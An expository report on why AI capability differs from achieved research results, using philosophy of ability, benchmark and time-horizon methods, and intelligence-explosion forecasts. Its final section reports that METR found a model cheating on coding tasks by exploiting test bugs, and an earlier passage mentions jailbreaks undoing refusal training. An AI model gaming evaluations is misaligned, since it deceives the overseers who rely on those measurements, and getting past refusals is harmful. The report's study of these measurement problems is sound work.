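# AI capability and AI achievement: why being able to do research is not the same as getting results, and what this means for forecasts of AI progress

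## The question and the terms it needs

When people say that somebody "can do" a kind of work, they may mean a capability or an achievement. A capability is what a person or system would succeed at, reliably enough for the purpose, if given the task under suitable conditions. An achievement is an actual success that came from the competence of whoever gets the credit for it. A trained surgeon without an operating theatre still has her skill but performs no operations, so a health ministry that forecast next year's operations by counting its surgeons would overestimate the number.

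Artificial intelligence offers a similar case. AI systems beat human experts on some automatically scored research tasks. But when Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave leading systems two whole research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, experts rejected both of the resulting papers. Unlike the surgeon, who lacks only an operating theatre, the AI systems had computers, money and several days, so a shortage of means does not obviously explain the rejections.

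### Four claims in one sentence

"AI can do AI research" may make any of four claims, each stronger than the one before it:

1. The system can succeed at research tasks sometimes.
2. It succeeds at them reliably.
3. It produces results that other people accept and use.
4. The field moves faster because of it.

People often offer evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for the next. In May 2026, a chart of the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time set off alarm online. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold does not measure reliable performance. He is right that the chart supports the first claim and leaves the second open, though how much this matters depends on the work. Where a wrong answer is easy to spot, a system that fails half the time may be reliable enough, because the user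 can run it again.

The step from the second claim to the third can fail too. METR (2025), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tested an AI system on a small set of real software tasks. The system's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review. The small sample and the system's age make this a poor guide to today's pass rate, but it shows that automated tests and human review can give very different results for the same work.

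Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides an example of the last step. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because merged code has gone into the company's shared codebase, this is some evidence for the third claim. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and he notes that others at METR disagree. This kind of gain is called uplift, meaning how much more a person or an organisation gets done with AI than without it. Doubling what each researcher gets done might not double the pace of the field, because researchers may all be waiting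 for the same computers to run their experiments.

What follows climbs this ladder from the bottom.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model here is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of text and other data until it can answer questions, write code and do similar tasks. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal. It may spend hours or days opening files, running code, reading error messages and trying again.

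A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A program usually does the scoring. RE-Bench, for instance, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. PostTrainBench asks agents to train small language models further, then measures how well those models answer questions. Kirgis and colleagues grant that automatic scoring makes a test objective, repeatable and cheap to run at scale. But it also limits the test to work whose success someone could define as a metric in advance. That excludes deciding which hypotheses are worth testing and recognising when an approach has failed and it is best to start over.

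Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from history to computer science. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is almost no room for scores to rise. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Those scores are also hard to compare with scores on the harder test that replaces it.

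### Time horizons and the capability index

METR's answer to the problem of comparison was to measure tasks by how long they take people. The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR has skilled people do the tasks and records their times, runs each model about eight times on every task, and then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

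p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model in question. The 50% horizon is the t at which a − b ln t equals zero. For 80% success the odds are four to one, so a − b ln t must equal ln 4, and a little algebra gives an 80% horizon equal to the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b). With b = 1, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two. With b = 0.5, where success falls off more gently as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is only half an hour. So the same headline figure can go with quite different degrees of reliability.

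Lee puts the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second estimate is imprecise, with METR's confidence interval running from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the hardest tasks in the set take people only about 30 hours, so METR has little evidence for setting an upper limit when a model solves some of them.

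The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. They are also specific to the kind of task METR used, mostly software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen, and estimated one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

A capability index instead combines many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, and old and new models remain comparable after the early benchmarks have saturated. Unlike hours, its points have no everyday meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names the index and the time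 horizon as the two common measures of AI capability and warns that both have flaws. One flaw of the index is that it does not measure what its benchmarks leave out.

### The steps of AI research

How much the benchmarks leave out depends on what AI research consists of. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, cite a study of AI researchers that adds communication and the study of other people's work. If one follows a finding all the way to the model it improves, the steps are roughly these:

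1. Choose a question, after reading what others have done and ranking the candidate ideas.
2. Design an experiment that would settle it.
3. Write and debug the code, and collect or generate the data.
4. Run the experiment, sometimes across many machines, and watch for failures.
5. Analyse the results, and change course if the idea has not worked.
6. Write the finding up so that colleagues can check it.
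7. Put it into the training run of a new model.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more, and that experiments with little computing power may reveal little about what works at full scale. A finding can therefore pass the first six steps and fail at the seventh.

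Companies tend to split this work between research engineers, who write the code and keep the experiments running, and research scientists, who choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret odd results. Much of what the scientists contribute is called research judgment, which is skill at choosing questions, deciding what evidence would settle them, and dropping a line of work that fails. The benchmarks mostly test the engineers' work. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark that tested proposing experiments or setting a research direction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues conclude that, for forecasting, rising scores can show that automated research is getting closer but not how far away it is.

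AI agents also do better at some engineering tasks than others. According to company records in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Unlike surgery, AI research makes a product that can do some of the work of making the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

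Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Writers disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by Ord's definition but not by the newspaper's, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun. This report uses the broader definition.

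An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the term to mean that advances arrive within months or less when they would otherwise take years. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter mathematical definition, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord, who works with such equations, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Cunningham and colleagues call the weaker, more practical case "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI alone can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. They also distinguish research that AI *could* do as well as humans at equal cost from research that AI actually does. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing research long after AI is able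 to take it over.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how ability turns into results. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. A model with a higher benchmark score adds to that workforce only to the extent that its ability produces findings that survive checking and reach a training run. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of such a loop as a product of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in an input. One of these elasticities links AI capability to the rate at which researchers improve their algorithms. Suppose that half of all potential improvements are lost, however capable the systems become. Progress is then slower at every point, but the elasticity does not change, and a loop strong enough to accelerate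 will still accelerate. If the lost share grows as capability rises, the elasticity falls and progress may never accelerate; if the share shrinks, the loop gets stronger. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large the gap between ability and results is, and whether it grows or shrinks as capability rises.

People who have studied figures from inside the AI companies disagree about how far AI's research ability is turning into results. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that progress there had sped up, mostly because of AI, with humans still directing the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be near. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI manages far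 shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

More data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement between the two sides. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, each side could explain the other's evidence. For example, models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. One observer might see this as a limit on their general intelligence, while another might blame clumsy software that somebody would soon fix.

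## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

The two observers agree about what the models did with a mouse and keyboard but disagree about what they could have done with better software, and a record of past behaviour does not settle that by itself. The same problem arises when we say what a person "can" do. Philosophers have proposed and attacked definitions of the word for centuries, and many of their counterexamples closely resemble cases that arise in AI testing.

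### Succeeding if one tried

The most prominent definition of ability is the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states that, on this analysis, a person S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. David Hume came close to this definition in 1748, when he described liberty as a power of acting or not acting as the will determines. The definition gets most ordinary cases right. For example, it implies that you can raise your arm, because you would succeed if you tried, but can't jump over a house. It also correctly implies that both facts remain true while you sit still.

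Judging ability by whether someone would succeed if they tried goes wrong when an attempt turns out untypically. In his 1956 lecture *Ifs and Cans*, J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt that he could have holed. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, but a good golfer who misses an easy putt can still make such putts. Anthony Kenny (1975) gave the reverse case, quoted in an earlier version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime has tried and succeeded, but still lacks the ability to hit it.

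Some people resist Kenny's verdict because if I tell you that the player can't hit the bull and the next dart hits it, I seem to have been wrong. *Abilities and Success* accepts that "can't" seems to imply "won't", and that past success seems to imply past ability. The paper nonetheless finds exceptions in cases like Kenny's, where the person's control is inexact. It ties the truth of ability claims to what a person's options settle and what they leave open, and throwing the dart leaves open where it lands. Alfred Mele's distinction between "simple" and "intentional" ability makes room for both reactions. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had a simple ability to roll it, since it happened, but no intentional ability, which requires some control. Only intentional ability is of much use for a forecast, because the result of one roll doesn't help predict the next.

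Kenny gives another example. Someone given a pack of cards face down can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. So a person can be able to do one of two things without being able to do either one in particular. Similarly, a system might be able to solve at least one of a hundred open problems without being able to solve any particular one. This broader ability is little assurance to a company that needs a specific problem solved.

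One way to handle the putt and the dart is to count more than one attempt, as Romy Jaster (2020) does. On a simplified version of her view, a person has an ability to do A if and only if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. By this test, the golfer has the ability and the darts player doesn't. The opening definition of capability, as success that is reliable enough for the purpose under suitable conditions, is similar. Both definitions leave open how high the success rate must be and which situations count, and much of the disagreement over what AI can do comes from people answering these two questions differently.

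Measuring ability by how often attempts succeed doesn't work for a person who cannot make an attempt. Keith Lehrer (1968) imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. The man would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one.

### What trying could mean for a model

A language model has no obvious will, so it is unclear what trying would mean for one. Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), adapted the conditional analysis to address this problem. They define a model as able to do A if there is some set of background conditions under which, across many instances of the task, it reliably succeeds at A when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing A. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the software picks each word, and any tools. They call this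 directedness "trying" for convenience and don't claim that it is trying in the full human sense.

They also offer a test for it. The output should change when an evaluator changes something in the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of 23 and 34 and the model outputs 57. If it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should produce 58, and rewording "what is 23 plus 34" as "give the sum of 23 and 34" should still produce 57. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The output is still correct, but replacing 23 with 24 doesn't change it. Copying explains this output better than adding does, so the evaluator doesn't count it as evidence for or against an ability to add.

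Discarding failures is risky because someone could explain away every one as a case where the model wasn't really trying, and then no evidence would count against any ability. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by asking evaluators to fix the test in advance, and they warn against confident claims when only a narrow range of outputs passes it. They also concede that the test is hard to apply to tasks where every change to the input matters. Research seems likely to be such a task, because it's much harder to tell which rewordings are harmless for a research question than for a sum.

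Models trained to refuse some requests, for example for hate speech, are a fairly exact counterpart to Lehrer's man. This training seems to change how often a model attempts the task more than how well it does when it tries. People have restored the behaviour with carefully designed prompts, known as jailbreaks, and with small amounts of further training. But if refusal training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt, most of us would say that it had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

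Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) proposed an amendment for such cases, under which a person is able to do A if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tries to perform it, she does A. Taking the sweet is not practically available to Lehrer's man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they do not say what makes an action practically available, and that practical availability is itself a notion of ability. It is easier to define for a language model, because the model's outputs have probabilities. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. On this account, a model trained to refuse every time lacks the ability, and a model that complies once in a thousand conversations has it to a very small degree.

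### General and specific ability

A concert pianist in a room without a piano still has what philosophers call the general ability to play. She lacks the specific ability, which also requires the opportunity: a working piano in front of her and nothing to stop her from playing. Defenders of the conditional analysis have used this distinction to answer Austin. They say the golfer who missed lacked the specific ability to hole that putt at that moment but kept the general ability to hole putts like it. This reply has some force in the case of the putt, but it doesn't work for the sweets.

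So far, "capability" has meant general capability, which a surgeon keeps even without an operating theatre. Forecasting results also requires knowing a system's specific capability, meaning whether it can do the task in its actual circumstances.

Conditions can also block an ability without removing it. A crystal glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, although it would not break if you struck it. Philosophers call this masking. Similarly, a company may place a filter between an AI model and its users that blocks every output of some harmful kind. The model keeps the general ability to produce such output, but the product that customers use lacks it. Randolph Clarke (2009) objects that if something would prevent me from acting, and I have no say over whether it is there, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to act, whatever capacity I retain. A customer only needs to know what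 the product can do, but someone worried that thieves might steal the model and run it without the filter needs to know what the model can do.

There is no obvious line between an AI system and its tools, as there is between a pianist and a piano. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of text fragments and gives a score to every possible next fragment. It needs other software to turn those scores into a sentence. This makes it unclear whether a model that cannot run an experiment without a terminal lacks an ability or an opportunity. Harding and Sharadin regard the answer as largely a matter of convention. They treat the surrounding software as background conditions, but allow that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests may count as part of the system.

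A convention about what counts as a capability does no harm if people state it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reader needs to know. This includes the system's name, its version, and whether it is the original model or one that someone has trained further. It also includes the "operational context", which covers the means of access, the settings, the tools, the hardware where it matters, and the inference budget, meaning how much text or how many queries the evaluator allowed. A claim such as "this version, with a terminal and a budget of so many words, solves these tasks at this rate" leaves far less to argue about than "AI can do this". The paper also separates capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which measure what happens when people use a system in real settings. Impact evaluations typically involve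 human subjects and treat the AI's help as an intervention, much as a medical trial treats a drug.

An ability can also be limited by the circumstances in which its owner can exercise it. Simon Kittle (2015) calls an ability local if that range of circumstances is narrow and global if it is wide. A tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court with hardly any wind has the general ability to serve, even when no court is near, but the ability is local. A system that solves programming tasks only when the files are tidy and the goal is explicit has a similarly local ability, and its owners will find out how local when they use it on their own files.

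### Competence, performance and elicitation

People misspeak, get distracted and forget how their sentences began, even in a language they know well. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) therefore distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion and under particular constraints. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. If a person and a machine work under different constraints, a difference in their scores may come from those constraints and be poor evidence of a difference in ability.

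The conditions that limit a language model's performance can look trivial. Scores often rise when the prompt includes a few worked examples or asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers have raised models' scores on a test of abstract visual puzzles just by changing how the software splits the puzzles into text fragments. Finding conditions under which a system shows an ability it has is called elicitation, and people do it through prompting, tools, budget and training.

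Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples help mainly by showing the model which task to attempt, while written-out reasoning raises its chance of success once it is attempting the right task. If they are right, a model that scores poorly without worked examples may have been attempting the wrong task, so its score does not establish the limit of what it can do.

All this makes it harder to compare two models fairly, since the same prompt may suit one better than the other. HELM, a large evaluation project of 2022, still used the same prompts for every model. Its researchers knew that tailored prompts would give better results and might change the ranking, but they regarded prompting as part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. I don't think either side is mistaken, because their aims differ. Giving every model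 the same ordinary prompt is a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will get. Evaluators need tailored prompts to find out what a model could do for a company with a strong motive to get the most out of it.

### How often is often enough

Even with the conditions settled, someone has to choose the success rate that counts as having a capability. Without one, a language model would count as capable of any task with a correct text answer, because in theory it gives every possible text a probability above zero and would eventually produce the answer. The same would be true of a program that picked words at random. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Tasks count as impossible for the model if its chance of success is below a tiny number ε, and as reliably solvable if the chance is at least δ. The model solves tasks between the two thresholds occasionally. The lower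 threshold rules out the random-word program, and the upper one is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. But the mathematics doesn't determine δ, which could be anything above 0 and up to 1.

The choice can reverse a comparison between two systems, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show with a toy example of three questions. One system, which I'll call uneven, answers two of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the remaining one 0.3% of the time. The other, steady system gets each of the three right half the time. If a system's chance of success on one try is p, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

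1 − (1 − p)^k

In 256 tries, the uneven system's chance of solving the hard question is 1 − 0.997^256, or about 0.54. Its average over the three questions is (1 + 1 + 0.54)/3, or about 0.85. The steady system is practically certain to solve all three. The table adds other standards for judging the same two systems.

| Standard | Uneven system (0.9, 0.9, 0.003) | Steady system (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
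| Average success on one try | 0.601 | 0.5 |
| Average success within 2 tries | 0.662 | 0.75 |
| Average success within 256 tries | about 0.85 | about 1.0 |
| Questions solved at least 80% of the time | 2 of 3 | none |
| Questions solved at least half the time | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The uneven system is better if you get one try, and the steady system is better if you get two or more. If being able to do a question means getting it right at least 80% of the time, the steady system can't do any of them.

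Kim and colleagues found a similar divergence in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems with known answers and a program rewards correct attempts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, a small mathematics model, this training raised single-try accuracy on 500 test problems from 60.6% to 74.2%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%. For a second small model, single-try accuracy rose from 54.9% to 63.6%, while the 256-try figure stayed at 95.8%.

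Their explanation is that training samples a handful of answers to each problem, say eight, and if all eight are wrong, the problem has no effect on the model. Problems that the model already solves fairly often therefore have the most influence on training, sometimes at the expense of the hardest ones. The experiments covered two small models, one subject and one family of training algorithms, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. They do show that the question "did training make the model more capable?" can have two defensible answers. Kim and colleagues use "capability" only for success within many tries, whereas this report uses it for success often enough for the purpose, which could be one try in two or one in 256.

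Whether a model that is right in only some of its attempts is useful depends largely on how easily users can spot wrong answers. In the same experiments, before the extra training, the small mathematics model produced at least one correct answer in 256 tries for 97.2% of the test problems. When the researchers picked the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the solution, they were right on only 72.0%. A user who can check answers gets the higher figure, while one who can't is closer to the lower figure and may have no good way to tell which answers are wrong. Usefulness also depends on how long each attempt takes. Making 256 attempts at a school mathematics problem takes little computing time, but it is impractical for a task that ties up a company's computers for three months per attempt.

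Training also makes it hard to tell whether an ability was brought out or newly supplied. Harding and Sharadin count a model as a new model after further training, but accept that if a very small amount of training is enough to produce an ability, it was probably there already. Another way to tell is to compare how often models succeed when given many tries. Kim and colleagues compared a small base model with two versions that had learned from a stronger model's answers. One had learned only from solutions to problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Its single-try accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead disappeared as the number of tries grew, which looks like elicitation of an existing ability. The other, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had learned from 800,000 answers. It solved 70.0% of a set of competition problems within 256 tries, against 56.7% for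 the base model, which did no better with 512 tries, so this looks more like teaching. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge in DeepSeek's data. They may be right, but the first version learned from at most 30,000 answers, so the amount of training could be part of the explanation.

### What passing and failing show

Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from tests. A test is sound for a capability if only systems with that capability pass it, so passing shows that a system has the capability. A test is complete if every system with the capability passes it, so failing shows that a system lacks it. Real tests are sound and complete only to a degree, and many have much more of one property than the other.

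Tests of language understanding have turned out to be unsound more than once. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored highly at judging whether one statement follows from another. Three simple rules explained much of its success, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on sentences written so that the rules gave wrong answers. Later, researchers testing causal reasoning found that GPT-4 had largely memorised one of the standard sets of questions. Both models gave right answers by using a different and less useful ability than the one the test was named for, and new questions exposed the difference. Success can also come from luck or cheating, which raises the separate question of who deserves credit for a result.

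Recording only passes and failures also discards information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts from saturated benchmarks still contain evidence of the models' capability. In its strongest method, a judge compares transcripts in pairs, roughly as a teacher might compare two pupils who both got full marks and see that one found the test easier. The useful evidence appeared throughout the transcripts, though in some domains it was in the models' reasoning and tool use, not in their messages.

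Failures need to be interpreted at least as carefully as successes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model can fail a single question for reasons other than a missing capability, such as an accident in generating the text, ambiguous wording, or scoring software that could not read the answer. The paper therefore assigns capabilities only on the basis of "slices", which are groups of questions that share similar conditions, and looks for a consistent pattern across them.

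Repeated trials help rule out the possibility that a model failed by chance. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question 256 times out of 256, its chance of success on a single try is, with 95% confidence, below about 1.2%. But that bound holds only for the prompt, tools and settings used in those trials. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Finding one such set is enough to establish the ability, but establishing inability means ruling out every set, including prompts that nobody has thought of. Failure therefore shows inability only to the extent that the elicitation was adequate, and in practice evaluators can only estimate how likely it is that the model lacks the ability.

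Bayes' theorem gives that probability. Suppose you think it equally likely that a system can or cannot produce a certain kind of research result. If it can, each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if it can't, no attempt will succeed. After n attempts without a result, the probability that it can is

P(able | n failures) = 0.5 × 0.9^n / (0.5 × 0.9^n + 0.5)

If you start out thinking that a system is equally likely to be unable to do a task or to succeed at it one time in ten, then after two failed attempts the probability that it is able is 0.81/1.81, or about 45%, so you have learned almost nothing. After fifty failures the probability is about 0.5%, and you can be fairly sure that the system is unable. How strongly a lack of results counts as evidence of inability therefore depends on the number of serious attempts. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment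 do not rule out a system that could get one paper in ten past expert reviewers, which would fail twice in a row 81% of the time. They are stronger evidence against a system that was supposed to succeed nine times in ten.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something in the set-up, such as a broken tool, would make even an able system fail every time. Fifty failures then leave about a 17% probability that the system is able, and five thousand more in the same set-up would barely lower it. To show that a system lacks a capability, it is better to vary the prompts and tools, and to check that the set-up works on similar tasks the system is known to manage, than to repeat the same attempt.

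### Why had models that knew so much discovered nothing?

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorised an enormous part of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice connections, and might see that two facts from different areas of medicine pointed to a cure. Many people have repeated the question since, usually as a reason to doubt that the models were as capable as their test scores implied.

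Amodei replied that the models had enough knowledge but were not yet skilled enough to combine it. He thought they were close, particularly in biology, where knowing many facts helps a lot. On this view, the models had made no discoveries because they lacked the ability, which they would gain with further progress.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a different answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People find connections while their minds wander, but a chat model has no equivalent, since it runs when a user prompts it and then stops. Branwen proposed a program that would repeatedly pick pairs of facts, prompt a model to look for a link between them, and use a second model to discard the dull ones. This would be expensive because nearly all pairs would yield nothing interesting. Patel's comparison is also open to doubt, because no one has ever memorized that much. We can only guess what such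 a person would notice, and ordinary people miss many connections among the things they do know.

The Bayes calculation helps here if it counts only the relevant attempts. By 2023 chatbots had answered a vast number of prompts, but people were mostly asking for things like emails, summaries and computer code. Serious attempts at a discovery, with good prompts and someone to check the results, were rare. The lack of discoveries was therefore weak evidence about what the models could have found if people had asked them to look. It was much stronger evidence about whether they noticed things unasked, because every conversation about medicine was a chance to do so. Capability as defined here covers only what models can do when asked, so Patel's argument was a good one for a lack of initiative but not for a lack of ability. Initiative may matter just as much, though, to someone deciding how many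 human researchers to keep.

AI models made discoveries in mathematics in 2026, so the premise that they make none no longer holds. Those models were newer and stronger than the models of 2023, so we can't tell from their results whether Amodei or Branwen was right about the earlier ones.

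## What counts as achieving a result, and whose achievement it is

When we say that a model discovered something, we claim more than that it searched for it or was able to find it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained the difference between searching and finding in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

### Searching and finding

Ryle called words like "search", "treat" and "run" task verbs, and words like "find", "cure" and "win" achievement verbs. A task verb describes what somebody does, while an achievement verb also implies that some further fact holds. If a doctor cures a patient, she has treated him and he has recovered. If a runner wins, she has run and finished ahead of the others. A mathematician proves a theorem only if the theorem follows from the premises.

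An achievement depends on a fact outside the activity, so even a complete description of the activity doesn't establish the achievement. A doctor who claims a cure has to withdraw the claim if the patient turns out to be still ill, even though nothing about the treatment has changed. An AI agent's records can show that it searched a database thoroughly, but whether it found anything depends on what was in the database.

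Ryle's further fact is still not enough for a forecast. He noticed that people sometimes find things they were not looking for. Someone who trips over a gold coin has found it just as surely as someone who spent a week with a metal detector, but the first person's success has no link to any skill.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the American philosopher Ernest Sosa uses an archer's shot to explain how success must be connected to skill. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Suppose that a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the arrow hit the target thanks to the second gust. The opening definition of achievement requires something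 close to aptness.

Sosa later divided a complete competence into three parts: the skill, the condition of the person who has it, and the situation. A good driver keeps her skill while she is asleep, but she can drive well only when she is awake and sober and the road isn't icy. The three parts fit an AI agent quite well.

| Part | Driver | AI agent | What helps if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
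| Skill | Knowing how to drive | What training has left in the model | More training, or a new model |
| Condition | Awake and sober | The prompt, the settings, the reasoning budget, and the text the model has accumulated so far | Better elicitation |
| Situation | A dry, well-lit road | Working tools, data, permissions and computing power | Money, engineering and access |

General ability is roughly the first row alone, and specific ability needs all three. The line between the second and third rows is partly conventional, like the line between models and their tools, but the last column shows why it is useful. If an agent fails because a tool is broken, somebody may fix the tool that afternoon, whereas if the model lacks the skill, its owner may have to wait for the next training run.

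An apt success, meaning one due to skill, also doesn't guarantee another. An archer's shot can be apt even if the wind was about to rise and would have ruined the same shot a minute later. So a single apt discovery is better evidence of skill than of how often that skill will lead to more discoveries.

Deciding whether to shoot at all takes another kind of competence. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa described a hunter who has to judge which targets are worth a shot, given her skill and the risk of missing. She might hit a very distant animal through sheer skill, which makes the shot apt, even though she chose it badly. Research judgment is largely competence of this second kind, and an agent could be excellent at carrying out research tasks without having it.

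### Does an achievement have to be difficult?

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford divides an achievement into a process and a product, and requires that the process be difficult and competently cause the product. She thinks difficulty depends on how much effort the process takes the person doing it. Tying your shoes is normally not an achievement, but it may be one for someone recovering from a hand injury.

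It's hard to say what would count as effort for a model. Computing time seems a poor candidate, because a factory press also uses a lot of energy and nobody thinks it tries hard. A model's long and expensive training resembles the years of practice that partly explain why we admire a pianist who plays a difficult piece with ease, but the engineers made the effort during that training. On Bradford's account, then, a success that comes easily to a machine is probably not the machine's achievement, though it may be the achievement of the people who built it.

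Bradford wants to explain why achievements are worth having in a human life, and effort plausibly matters to that. Effort matters much less to a forecast, because a vaccine designed in one afternoon protects as many people as one that took ten years. The definition used here therefore leaves out difficulty. Difficulty is still useful as evidence, since we learn more about a system's competence when it solves a problem that many skilled people have failed to solve than when it solves a routine one.

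Her competence condition is harder for the humans to meet. On her view, a person causes something competently only if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their activity brings it about. Someone who types one sentence and receives a finished result a day later may have very few. If the model can't achieve anything because it makes no effort, and the person didn't achieve the result because they don't understand how it came about, the result may be nobody's achievement. Sosa's account avoids this odd conclusion because credit depends only on whose competence explains the success.

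### Success by exploiting the scoring

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

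| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

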